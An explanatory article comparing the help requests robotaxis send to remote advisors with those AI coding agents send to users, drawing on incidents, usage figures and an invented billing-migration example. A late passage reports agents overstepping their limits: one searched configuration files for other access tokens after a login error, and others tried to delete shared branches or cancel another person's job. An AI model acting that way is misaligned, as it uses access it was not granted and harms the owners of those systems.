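# Narrow driving questions and open-ended AI agent questions: how the scope of a help request affects human answers

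## What is a help request, and who answers it?

A help request is a message that an automated system sends to a person to get information, a decision or permission. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis that now carry passengers in several US cities, send them to staff in distant offices. AI agents, which write code and do other work on a computer, send them mostly to their users. People need quite different knowledge to answer the two kinds of request.

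On 12 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The wording comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice by the US National Transportation Safety Board. In an example from the developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, an agent helping to plan a mobile app might ask its user whether to build one version for all phones ("cross-platform") or a separate version for each type ("native"). A stranger with a live picture of the street can answer the bus question, but the answer to the app question depends on who will use the app, what the developers know how to maintain and how much money they have, none of which is in the question.

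A robotaxi's driving system is the software and sensors that drive it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Whoever answers a help request in either setting is the responder. A responder who helps a robotaxi from a distance is a remote advisor, although companies use their own titles. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) reports fleet response specialists at Waymo, teleassist specialists at Aurora and a "mobility manager" at Nissan. Waymo now also calls its remote advisors agents, so they could be confused with AI agents.

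### Remote assistance and remote driving

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016, is the usual authority on the difference between remote driving and remote assistance. It uses the term "dynamic driving task", which includes noticing and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, steering, braking and accelerating. In remote driving, a distant person performs some or all of this task in real time. In remote assistance, a remote advisor supplies information when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The driving system still performs the whole task, including steering.

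Remote assistance can tolerate more delay than remote driving. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that SAE sets no real-time requirement for remote assistance, because the car should be safe while it waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The technical name for this safe fallback is a minimal risk condition. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no research or federal standard has identified an equivalent limit for assistance.

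Other standards bodies draw much the same line. BSI (2023), the British standards institution, excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. ISO (2025) treats automated, remotely assisted and remotely driven operation as separate states in its standard for low-speed vehicles. The terms are not yet settled, though. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a United Nations text on automated driving, lacked agreed definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A later proposal would define both terms as support with tactical decisions for a system that still does all the driving.

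Some companies also let remote staff move a car in limited circumstances. Tesla said in its reply to Markey that its remote staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

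The bus question is also hard to classify, because recognising an object is part of the driving task, which the driving system is supposed to perform by itself, yet SAE's examples of remote assistance include classifying objects. Bogdoll and colleagues noticed this conflict and, lacking a clear rule, counted such systems as assistance. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. A remote advisor is not driving in the sense of working the controls, but a person who answers "yes" or "no" about a school bus comes close to driving if that means making the judgement that decides what the car does next.

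Either way, help arrives only if the system detects that it needs help. Koopman, quoted in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, worries about the safety of a vehicle that fails to call and is "driving confused without realizing it", not one that calls often. Anthropic similarly cautions that its coding agent, Claude Code, may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

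### Where the time goes

Waymo's reply to Markey puts the average time from a car's request to the delivery of advice at "a matter of seconds". That total has several components, and they do not grow for the same reasons:

answer time = pick-up + orientation + decision + delivery

Pick-up time is the time from when a request is sent until a person starts to look at it. It increases when every responder is busy or, for an AI agent's request, when the one person who can answer is away.

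Orientation time is the time the responder needs to understand the situation before deciding anything. It grows with the amount of background the responder has to find, read or remember.

Decision time is the choosing itself. Close options and high stakes lengthen it, and so does having to consult somebody else.

Delivery covers entering the answer and sending it back to the system. It takes longer when the connection is slow or the responder has to write the answer out in full.

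These parts can repeat. If a responder replies with a question, another round starts, with its own pick-up time for the requester.

Most public figures on robotaxi response times measure network delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, and Markey's office found averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered. Delays of that size matter if the picture on the advisor's screen is out of date, but they account for little of the time when an answer takes several seconds, since even a round trip to Waymo's overseas centres takes only about half a second. Waymo distinguishes this transmission delay from the time taken to assign a request, review it and issue a response. Motional, another robotaxi developer, measures how long its staff take to connect to a request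 and how long they take to resolve it. This isolates pick-up time reasonably well but combines orientation and decision time.

Delivery can take effort when the asker is an AI agent, because the person may have to compose a reply. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the developers of Claude Code report that answering its questions in plain text seemed to take people unnecessary time, so they built a tool that presents multiple-choice options. Options save typing and probably shorten the decision, but they help less with orientation. A user who has forgotten how the project stores its data still has to look it up.

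### How wide is the question?

Responders can answer a scene-bounded request from what the sensors show now and general rules they already know. For an AI agent, the "scene" is whatever the request shows on the screen. The answer to an open-ended request depends on history, goals or authority that the request does not show. Four tests help classify a request, and most of them give different results for the two opening examples.

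| Test | Is this a school bus with active signals? | Cross-platform or native? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the needed information in the request? | Yes, if the cameras have a clear view | No: it lies with the users, the budget and the team |
| Is the set of answers finite? | Yes: "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" | Two on the screen, but the best reply may be a third plan |
| Does general training suffice? | Yes: road rules and practice with the tools | No: general expertise helps, but the answer depends on this project |
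| Can the asker check the answer? | Only in part | Hardly: the answer is a statement of what the user wants |

The information test covers everything the responder can see from the request, and a remote advisor can see a lot. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live views from the car's exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it, and a way to rewind the recording. An advisor asked which lane a row of oddly placed traffic cones closes can look at the cones and rewind the recording to check.

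The last test is the hardest for the bus question. A driving system can check some kinds of advice against its own sensors. In one case Waymo describes, a car delayed taking an advisor's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Checking an advisor's identification of an object is much harder, because the system asked when it was unsure what the object was. A request can therefore be narrow in every other respect and still leave the asker vulnerable to a bad answer. In Austin, the advisor wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on past the bus.

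All four tests are matters of degree, and they can give different results. If an AI agent lacks a password, only the few people who have it can help, whatever training others have, but the agent can check immediately whether the password it receives works. A permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse one specific action, has two possible answers, but the information needed to choose between them varies. A prompt to create a test file in an empty folder contains nearly everything the responder needs. A prompt to delete a folder of old records looks just as simple, but the right answer may depend on whether a colleague still uses them.

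A short list of options can mislead in the same way, because the range of possible right answers may be wider than the list. Anthropic's question tool allows two to four options per question, and the documentation suggests adding a free-text field because the options will not always cover what the user wants.

Robotaxis also produce open-ended work. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian on 24th Street in Santa Monica, a remote advisor called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. An advisor needs more than the camera feed to deal with an injured person, the police and a stationary car. Waymo gives such events to its most senior advisors, the Event Response Team, who also speak to riders and arrange towing. Robotaxis and AI agents therefore both produce narrow and open-ended requests, but in different proportions, and Waymo sends the open-ended ones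 to a separate team.

### Requests that wait and requests that do not

A blocking request makes the system wait for an answer. With a non-blocking request, the system continues and may resolve the problem itself while the person is still looking at it.

Most of Waymo's requests are non-blocking in this sense. The driving system keeps taking in information and making decisions after it has asked, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the system resolves the question before an advisor answers. This can happen when a lorry moves or a gap opens. Motional describes a process closer to blocking, in which the car stops safely and sends its proposed plan, and an advisor approves the plan or suggests another. If remote advice cannot resolve the situation, the car stays where it is, and the company may send someone out to it. The driving system controls the vehicle throughout, but the trip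 has stopped.

AI agents also differ in whether they stop work while waiting for an answer. When Claude Code uses its question tool, it stops until the user replies. A request made through Anthropic's developer kit can stay pending indefinitely, and a developer who expects a long wait can have the program shut down and resume later from a saved session. *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, a page of release notes for the coding tool Cursor, describes an agent that continues reading files, making edits and running commands while waiting for an answer, then uses the answer when it arrives.

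When a request is blocking, the system waits for the answer, so each minute the person takes to reply delays the task by a minute. A non-blocking request avoids this delay but can waste work. An agent that has spent twenty minutes building the cross-platform version may have to discard it if the user chooses native. With a permission prompt, the agent must wait for approval before taking the action, such as deleting files, and can at most work on something else in the meantime.

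### The pool and the owner

A robotaxi's request goes to whoever is free and qualified. Waymo had about 70 remote advisors on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of around 3,000 vehicles. Its software assigns each request to an available advisor certified for that type of request, who then returns to the pool. About half of the advisors work in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through vendor companies. Tesla also runs a queue, and its staff connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. Neither company's system requires the advisor to have seen the car or the street before.

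An AI agent's request usually goes to the person who set the task. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, by default, requires the user to approve each action, and its clarifying questions go to the same user. Developers can change who receives a request, for example by sending an alert through a messaging service or connecting the agent to a company's approval system, so a manager or colleague may answer instead. But there is rarely a pool of people who could all answer equally well.

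Each arrangement shortens a different part of the answer time. A staffed pool keeps pick-up short, and it works as long as the request includes the facts needed to answer it. The owner of a task already knows much of the background, which ought to shorten orientation, but has other things to do and often has nobody to stand in. The owner also may not know the answer. For example, a user who asked for an app may never have thought about which phones it should run on.

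## What do robotaxis ask, and how does a remote advisor answer?

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's 2024 post on its remote advisors gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where someone has set out the traffic cones in an unusual pattern, which might close a lane or only shift it to one side. The driving system sends a request to confirm which lane the cones close. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the system sends requests when more context might help, including in some cases where it could confidently carry on. The car brakes and swerves on its own, so these requests are not meant for avoiding crashes.

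Waymo's software assigns the request to an advisor, who studies the camera views and the 3D picture. The car usually resolves the question before a reply arrives.

If the advisor does answer, the reply is short. Miller (2026) works through the cone case in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, a newsletter essay defending the practice. The advisor reports that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The driving system compares this with its own sensor data, then goes ahead, asks for clarification or stays where it is. The advisor then returns to the pool, and Waymo logs the exchange for audit.

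Some situations take more than one exchange. Once the road was clear, the car that had waited for a cyclist reversed to make space, and the advisor then proposed that it rejoin the road, which it did. Each suggestion is simple, but the advisor has to keep watching to see the result of the first before making the second.

### From cabin checks to suggested paths

Some requests are about the inside of the car rather than the road. Waymo's advisors check whether anyone is still in a car and whether the cabin is clean. Motional's advisors could not check these things by looking, because the company gives them no access to the cameras, sensors or microphones inside the car.

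Other requests call for a yes or no, like the school bus question in Austin. When a Waymo car detects a collision, staff receive an alert and confirm whether one happened, although the car should pull over whether or not they confirm it. Waymo's cars treat traffic lights that have lost power as a four-way stop, but The Spokesman-Review reports that they sometimes check with an advisor first. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" of requests. A request about a dead light is nearly as narrow as a request can be, because it concerns one junction that the advisor can see.

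With lane closures, the advisor starts to influence the route. Waymo describes three degrees of influence. The advisor can mark a lane as closed and leave the driving system to decide how to respond, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path for the system to evaluate. Advisors at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can also suggest a path. Their screens show the driving system's visual and audio input and its planned next move, so they can compare their own plan with the car's.

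At Motional and May Mobility, another operator of driverless vehicles, the vehicle proposes its own plan. In Motional's example, a pick-up area is crowded or temporarily blocked, and the advisor might replace the car's plan with two consecutive lane changes to reach an outer lane instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. At May Mobility, the advisor approves or suggests choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". This resembles an AI agent's permission prompt. The advisor may have no information about the street that the vehicle lacks, but the company has authorized the advisor to allow an exception.

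### Why a stranger can answer

The four tests of scope give similar results for most of these requests, with some differences in the second and fourth columns.

| Request | Is the needed information in the request? | Is the set of answers finite? | Does general training suffice? | Can the driving system check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone still in the car? | Usually, from the cabin cameras | Yes | Yes | In part |
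| Is this traffic light dead? | Yes, with a clear view | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Which lane do the cones close? | Usually | Yes | Yes, with road rules | In part: it can see whether the other lane is clear |
| May I carry out this plan? | Mostly | Yes, unless the advisor suggests another plan | Yes, with company rules | Obstacles yes, permission no |
| What path should I take? | Mostly | No | Yes, with practice in the tools | Obstacles yes, but not whether it is the best path |

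The suggested path is the most instructive row because it fails the second test, yet a stranger can still answer. An advisor could draw countless lines around a parked lorry, and any safe, legal one that gets the car past it will do. The advisor can see the available space, knows the traffic rules, and doesn't need to ask what the trip is for because the rider has already chosen the destination.

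This works because the taxi company and its riders agree on what a successful trip is before any request is sent, so nobody has to explain it at each obstacle. The advisor also doesn't need to remember earlier trips. Knowing that the cones have been in the street for a week might help, but the cameras show where they are now.

Some answers still require a little judgement about authority. In another of Waymo's examples, a truck needs to get past a Waymo car on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars do not normally drive onto private driveways, but the advisor guides this car onto one to make more room for the truck. The advisor cannot know whether the driveway's owner would object, but most human drivers would use a driveway briefly for this purpose without asking, and the advisor can rely on the same custom.

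### What remains when the easy requests go

Motional is unusual in having published figures on what its robotaxis need remote help with. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved help with unusual stationary obstacles in the road. By March 2026, the share had fallen to about 6%. The company credits improvements in how its vehicles change lanes and otherwise avoid obstacles.

These are shares of a total that Motional did not give, so they can't by themselves show whether its advisors have less to do. Suppose its cars sent 100 requests in some period of 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the other 10 requests stayed at 10, a 6% share means that obstacle requests fell from 90 to fewer than one, and the total fell to about 11. But the share would also be 6% if the cars still sent 90 obstacle requests and the other requests had grown from 10 to 1,410. Motional's explanation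 makes a real fall in obstacle requests much more likely. Waymo also says that its requests per mile have fallen materially, though it gives no number.

They are better evidence of what kind of request is left. A static obstacle suits a remote advisor because it stays in place while the advisor looks, the cameras usually show enough of it, and the car only needs a way round. Those properties also make handling it easier to automate. Motional adds that plans reviewed by its advisors can become training data for the driving system. Everyday situations produce much more of this data than strange ones.

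So the remaining requests probably involve more moving traffic, more people giving directions and more odd arrangements at the kerb. They are not necessarily all open-ended. A trained stranger could still use the cameras to judge Motional's example of a current request, unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The company does not break down the other 94%, so the proportion that needs more than the camera view is unknown. The average request may well have become harder, even if each car now sends fewer.

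### When the camera view is not enough

A narrow request can turn into an open-ended one within minutes. "Is anyone still in the car?" is a yes-or-no question, but a "yes" may raise another question that the remote advisor cannot answer from the cameras.

Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes one such case. A Los Angeles rider, Ditto Kasendar, fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo trip. A remote advisor tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended. A sleeping rider can look much like a dying one on camera, and a remote advisor cannot shake the rider's shoulder to check, as a taxi driver could. If the advisor cannot tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. The city recorded 99 of these "sleeper"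 calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and a local emergency medical service official said that only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital.

Advisors also handle real emergencies. In December 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco detected "unusual activity" in the cabin. An advisor called to check on the rider and contacted 911. The rider, who was on her way to the hospital, gave birth in the back seat.

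Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police. The team also collects photographs, police reports and sensor logs, some of which Waymo needs for its reports to regulators. This work fails most of the tests for narrow scope. The team has to learn from people at the scene who is hurt, what the police want and whether the car can move, and it may have to choose between conflicting aims, such as clearing the road and keeping the evidence in place. General training in road rules does not cover this work, and the driving system has little ability to check the team's decisions.

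Sometimes a remote advisor's answer can't help because the car needs someone there in person. Waymo's cars cannot drive off with a door open, and passengers often forget to close one. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, tow-truck drivers can earn more than $20 through an app for closing a door. Waymo also has a roadside assistance service that sends people to retrieve cars.

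San Francisco's power cut showed how much physical work this can involve. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually in at least 63 cases, and that police or firefighters moved at least two of those cars. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Landymore reports in Futurism that Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, has since warned about how often police and firefighters have to deal with immobilised Waymos.

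### The ambulance in Austin

Just before 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, people in central Austin began calling 911 about a mass shooting on West Sixth Street. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car on its way to a rider tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways in the middle of Nueces Street, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what happened from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff, as Waymo's guide for emergency workers instructs. About 30 seconds later he was able to get into the front seat. While in contact with Waymo, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

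Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. By then the ambulance had taken another route, and city officials said the delay did not affect patients. Remote staff helped the officer take over the car, and the officer drove it away. The first report, Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), gave the impression that the car had driven itself away after the officer spoke to the company.

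A second blockage that night fits the usual picture of remote assistance better. According to The Austin Chronicle, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymo cars lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried to direct the cars south with hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the emergency workers contacted Waymo's remote staff.

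So remote advice apparently did work at Sixth and Guadalupe, once someone on the street had asked for it. "Is this firefighter waving me south?" is a narrow question, and an advisor with a clear view could answer it in seconds. It is unclear from the Chronicle's account whether the cars had already sent such a request. An Austin police lieutenant said that officers had seen automated vehicles struggle with human traffic control since July 2023, and that the vehicles obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers. If a car treats the traffic light as the signal to obey, it may detect no uncertainty and so send no request.

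Some of the decisions that night required more than a camera view. City staff expect companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency scene. To do that, someone at the company has to learn of the emergency, decide how far it extends and redirect the whole fleet. On 1 March the company excluded a much smaller area than the city expected, and did not do so quickly. Correctly answering one car's question about one street could not have fixed either problem.

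Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, told Axios that in new and uncertain situations, people have "an amazing ability to muddle through" and machine learning is at its worst. The officer's actions on Nueces Street support this, but being there also helped him. He could see the whole street, knew where the ambulance had to go and had the authority to move the car.

In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and told them to put resources into the problem immediately. In announcing the letter, NHTSA cited a clear pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and getting in the way of ambulances and firefighters.

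Waymo has also trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person, at over 150 agencies. But procedures differ between companies, and Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb, wants a single procedure for all of them. He told Transport Topics that a crew with four minutes to reach an emergency will not look up which company's car is in front of it.

### When remote staff take the wheel

Tesla addresses some of these problems by letting a remote worker drive the car. Staff can first try milder measures, which Tesla's reply to Markey lists as short nudges forwards or backwards, locking or unlocking the doors, restarting the system and changing the destination. Direct control is the last resort and must start from a standstill, after software has checked the connection and the state of the vehicle. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a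 police officer or a field worker, which is a reasonable aim after what happened on Nueces Street.

Tesla's crash reports show the risks. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes with a remote operator in control:

- In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. The operator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
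- In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour.
- In May 2026, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston drove over a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

The first two cars were in Austin and carried no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

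Crash reports contain only crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take control, so the three crashes could have come from ten attempts or several thousand. They still illustrate how a remote operator can lack a fact that the request seemed to contain. Tesla described the Houston stump as hidden, and someone standing beside the car might have noticed an obstacle that the operator could not see on the screen.

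Markey asked each company about crashes in which remote staff played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its reply of 26 March 2026, although two of the three crashes had already happened. The company said that answering some of Markey's questions would reveal trade secrets. The public learned about the first two crashes in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA.

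Electrek compares the Houston rescue with Waymo's unused tool for moving a car forward at 2 miles per hour. The two are only partly alike, because Waymo's tool moves the car only a short distance, with the steering angle fixed. Tesla's operators can steer the car, so they can get it out of many more kinds of trouble, but they can also drive it into an obstacle such as a fence.

### Advice or driving?

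Tesla openly allows remote driving in limited cases. Whether Waymo's advisors ever drive is harder to settle, because they only answer questions and make suggestions, which Waymo calls "advice, not control". Koopman argues that advice can amount to driving, most convincingly with the example of a traffic light. Noticing and responding to a red light is part of the driving task, so if the car asks a person what colour the light is and acts on the reply, that person has done part of the task.

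Waymo told the Senate in early February 2026 that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task and that an advisor's reply is just one additional input. Koopman objects that being in charge of a task does not mean doing every part of it. He also argues that the accelerator pedal has for decades been just one input to the computer that controls a car's wheels, yet the person pressing it is still driving.

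Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car could count as temporarily dropping from Level 4 to Level 2 on SAE's scale when it asks for help. At Level 4 the system drives without a human driver under the conditions it was built for, and at Level 2 a human must supervise it constantly. This part of the argument is weaker because Waymo's advisor, unlike a Level 2 driver, does not watch the road and cannot brake the car, which continues to respond to other vehicles while it waits.

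Before Waymo's letter of 17 February, Koopman asked for a written statement that the company's remote assistants are not drivers. The letter comes close to this, stating that Waymo does not use remote drivers and that its advisors "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Waymo also states that the system can reject any suggestion, and that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited the programme in 2025. The audit considered whether the work counts as remote assistance or remote driving, and Waymo reports that the programme met the industry's best practice. But Koopman disputes the industry's definition of assistance, and because the audit applied that definition, it can confirm only that Waymo stays within it.

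The other companies defend themselves similarly. Aurora compares its advisors to the dispatchers who already help human truck drivers. Nuro, which develops driving systems for other companies' vehicles, says its system will override an input that could create a risk. Miller compares the cars to taxi drivers who radio their dispatcher, and argues that it is better for a car to request help than to freeze or guess. Miller also thinks the industry caused some of the suspicion itself by preferring not to draw attention to its remote staff.

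Which side has the better case depends largely on the type of request. The companies do when an advisor suggests a path, because the car still has to confirm that the path is clear and steer along it. Koopman does when an advisor identifies a traffic light or a school bus, as the wrong answer in Austin in January showed. Calling both kinds of reply "advice" hides how much more the second can matter.

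Advisors' overall influence also depends on how often their answers change what a car does. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be a useful safeguard, but complains that the companies refused to disclose how often these staff intervene. Waymo reasonably objects that the raw number of requests means little, since the cars resolve most of them alone. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that altered the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too, as a trade secret.

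## What do AI agents ask, and what must a person know to answer?

The public evidence on why AI agents ask for help is more detailed than anything the robotaxi companies have released, though most of it comes from one company. For its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns. A turn begins when the user sends an instruction and ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Claude analysed each stop and the surrounding session, and grouped similar reasons for stopping. Staff merged some of the closest groups by hand.

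Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It also stopped to get diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). These add up to 92% because Anthropic listed only the common reasons.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic reads Anthropic's chart as showing that Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on those most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%. Some of the increase may come from Plan Mode, a setting in which Claude researches and proposes changes before making any.

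*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently found a much lower rate. In almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. These developers were early adopters, who may give clearer instructions than most people, and the two teams may also have counted questions differently.

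The breakdown by reason has had no such outside check. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions, so they relied on Claude's account of why Claude had stopped. The figures cover late 2025 to early 2026 and one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. They don't show how hard the questions were. "Choice between approaches" could mean picking one of two near-identical charting tools or deciding how a company will store its customer data for years.

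People also give agents information without being asked. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to or corrected the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts. Not every objection supplies a missing fact, but an agent may need context that it never asks for.

### Five kinds of context

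The answer to an agent's question can depend on five kinds of context that the request may not show:

- **The state of the work:** what the agent has already tried or changed, and whether anyone can undo it.
- **The code or records:** what the files or database contain, and how they came to be that way.
- **The surrounding systems:** what else reads, changes or relies on the thing in question.
- **The organisation's aims:** what the work is for, and how much delay, cost or imperfection is acceptable.
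- **Authority:** who may make this decision, which may not be the person reading the question.

Anthropic did not measure what users needed to know, so the entries below are judgements about a typical case of each kind.

| Reason for stopping | State of the work | Code or records | Surrounding systems | Aims | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between approaches (35%) | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
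| Diagnostic information (21%) | A little | Rarely | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Vague request (13%) | A little | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Credentials or access (12%) | Rarely | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Approval (11%) | Yes | Often | Often | Sometimes | Yes |

Of the questions AI agents ask, requests for diagnostic information are the most like a robotaxi's, because a person can answer them from what is in front of them. An agent might ask the user to open the app on a phone, press a button and report the error message. Anyone with that phone could do it without knowing the project's history. Unlike a robotaxi, though, the agent cannot see what the person is looking at.

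A request for credentials is also narrow, but the responder needs to know whether the agent should have the password, as well as where it is and which system the agent is trying to enter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A token found that way might well have worked, but somebody may have issued it for a different task, so Anthropic now aims to block such searches.

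An approval request needs only a yes or no, but Anthropic's other incidents show how much a person may need to know to answer it. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Before approving that, the responder has to know whether the user meant only the branches on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In both cases the agent's command was clear, but reading it would not tell the responder what the user meant or who owned the branches or the job.

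When a request is vague, the user usually knows the missing fact, unless they haven't decided yet. Sometimes it is also written down. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models several agents competing for one person's attention, gives the example of a purchasing agent that lacks a specification. Records of earlier orders may contain it, or only the manager may know. A coding agent's question about how a program should behave may already be answered in the project's tests or its list of past issues. The responder can't tell from the question's wording alone whether the answer is written down.

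Questions about which approach to take are the largest category and draw on nearly every kind of context. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Planning decisions often require knowledge outside programming. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. A skilled programmer from another company might understand the script better but not know which rules apply.

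Some of these choices are about when to stop. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines a project to speed up low-level code, in which Claude Code asked the person in charge 35 structured questions. Of these, 24 included an option to accept the current result or stop. To answer them, the person needed a view of how fast the code had to be. The largest gains came after the person had questioned a supposed limit or pointed the agent at a different part of the system, and none of them came after a message that supplied missing information. This is a single project, but it suggests that an agent can have all the facts it needs and still need someone else to decide what result is good enough.

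Choices between approaches and vague requests together make up 48% of the stops, and most of the answers depend on someone's goals. Only the diagnostic requests, about a fifth of the total, usually resemble a robotaxi's questions.

### An invented example: 412 accounts with two plans

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a company's billing data to a new system. Partway through, the agent finds 412 accounts that each have two active plan records with different prices. It asks whether to keep the newer or the older record. This question would fall into the largest category in Anthropic's study.

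A remote driving advisor who is asked to choose between two lanes near traffic cones can see all the cones on the screen. The person answering this AI agent's question also has two options, but the screen shows almost none of the information needed to choose between them.

| What the answer depends on | Kind of context | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has already moved any of these accounts, and can undo it | State of the work | The agent's log |
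| Why the duplicates exist | Code or records | Old import scripts and their logs, or the engineer who ran them |
| What each customer pays now | Code or records | Invoices and the card processor |
| What each customer agreed to pay | Code or records | Contracts and the sales team's emails |
| What else uses the plan record | Surrounding systems | The software that unlocks paid features, and finance's revenue reports |
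| Whether to honour a low price given by mistake | Aims | The head of finance, who may never have considered it |
| Who may change what a customer owes | Authority | The company's approval rules |

Suppose the duplicates have three causes. In 260 accounts, a faulty import recreated an old plan with a new date, so the older record is right. In 97, the customer upgraded and nobody closed the previous plan, so the newer record is right. In the other 55, a salesperson agreed to a special price by email, and neither record is right. Of the two options on the screen, "keep the newer" would be correct for 97 of the 412 accounts, or about 24%, and "keep the older" for 260, or about 63%.

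An agent with access to the logs and invoices could probably work out the first two causes. It couldn't read a salesperson's inbox without permission, and it wouldn't find any record of whether the company prefers to honour a mistaken price or correct it. The developer who started the job may remember the faulty import, but has probably never seen the emails and may have no right to decide what customers owe.

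### When a classifier reviews the actions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code by default asked the user before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. An update on 22 October said that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for recent versions used in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Some sessions still start in manual mode, including those in organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy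 law.

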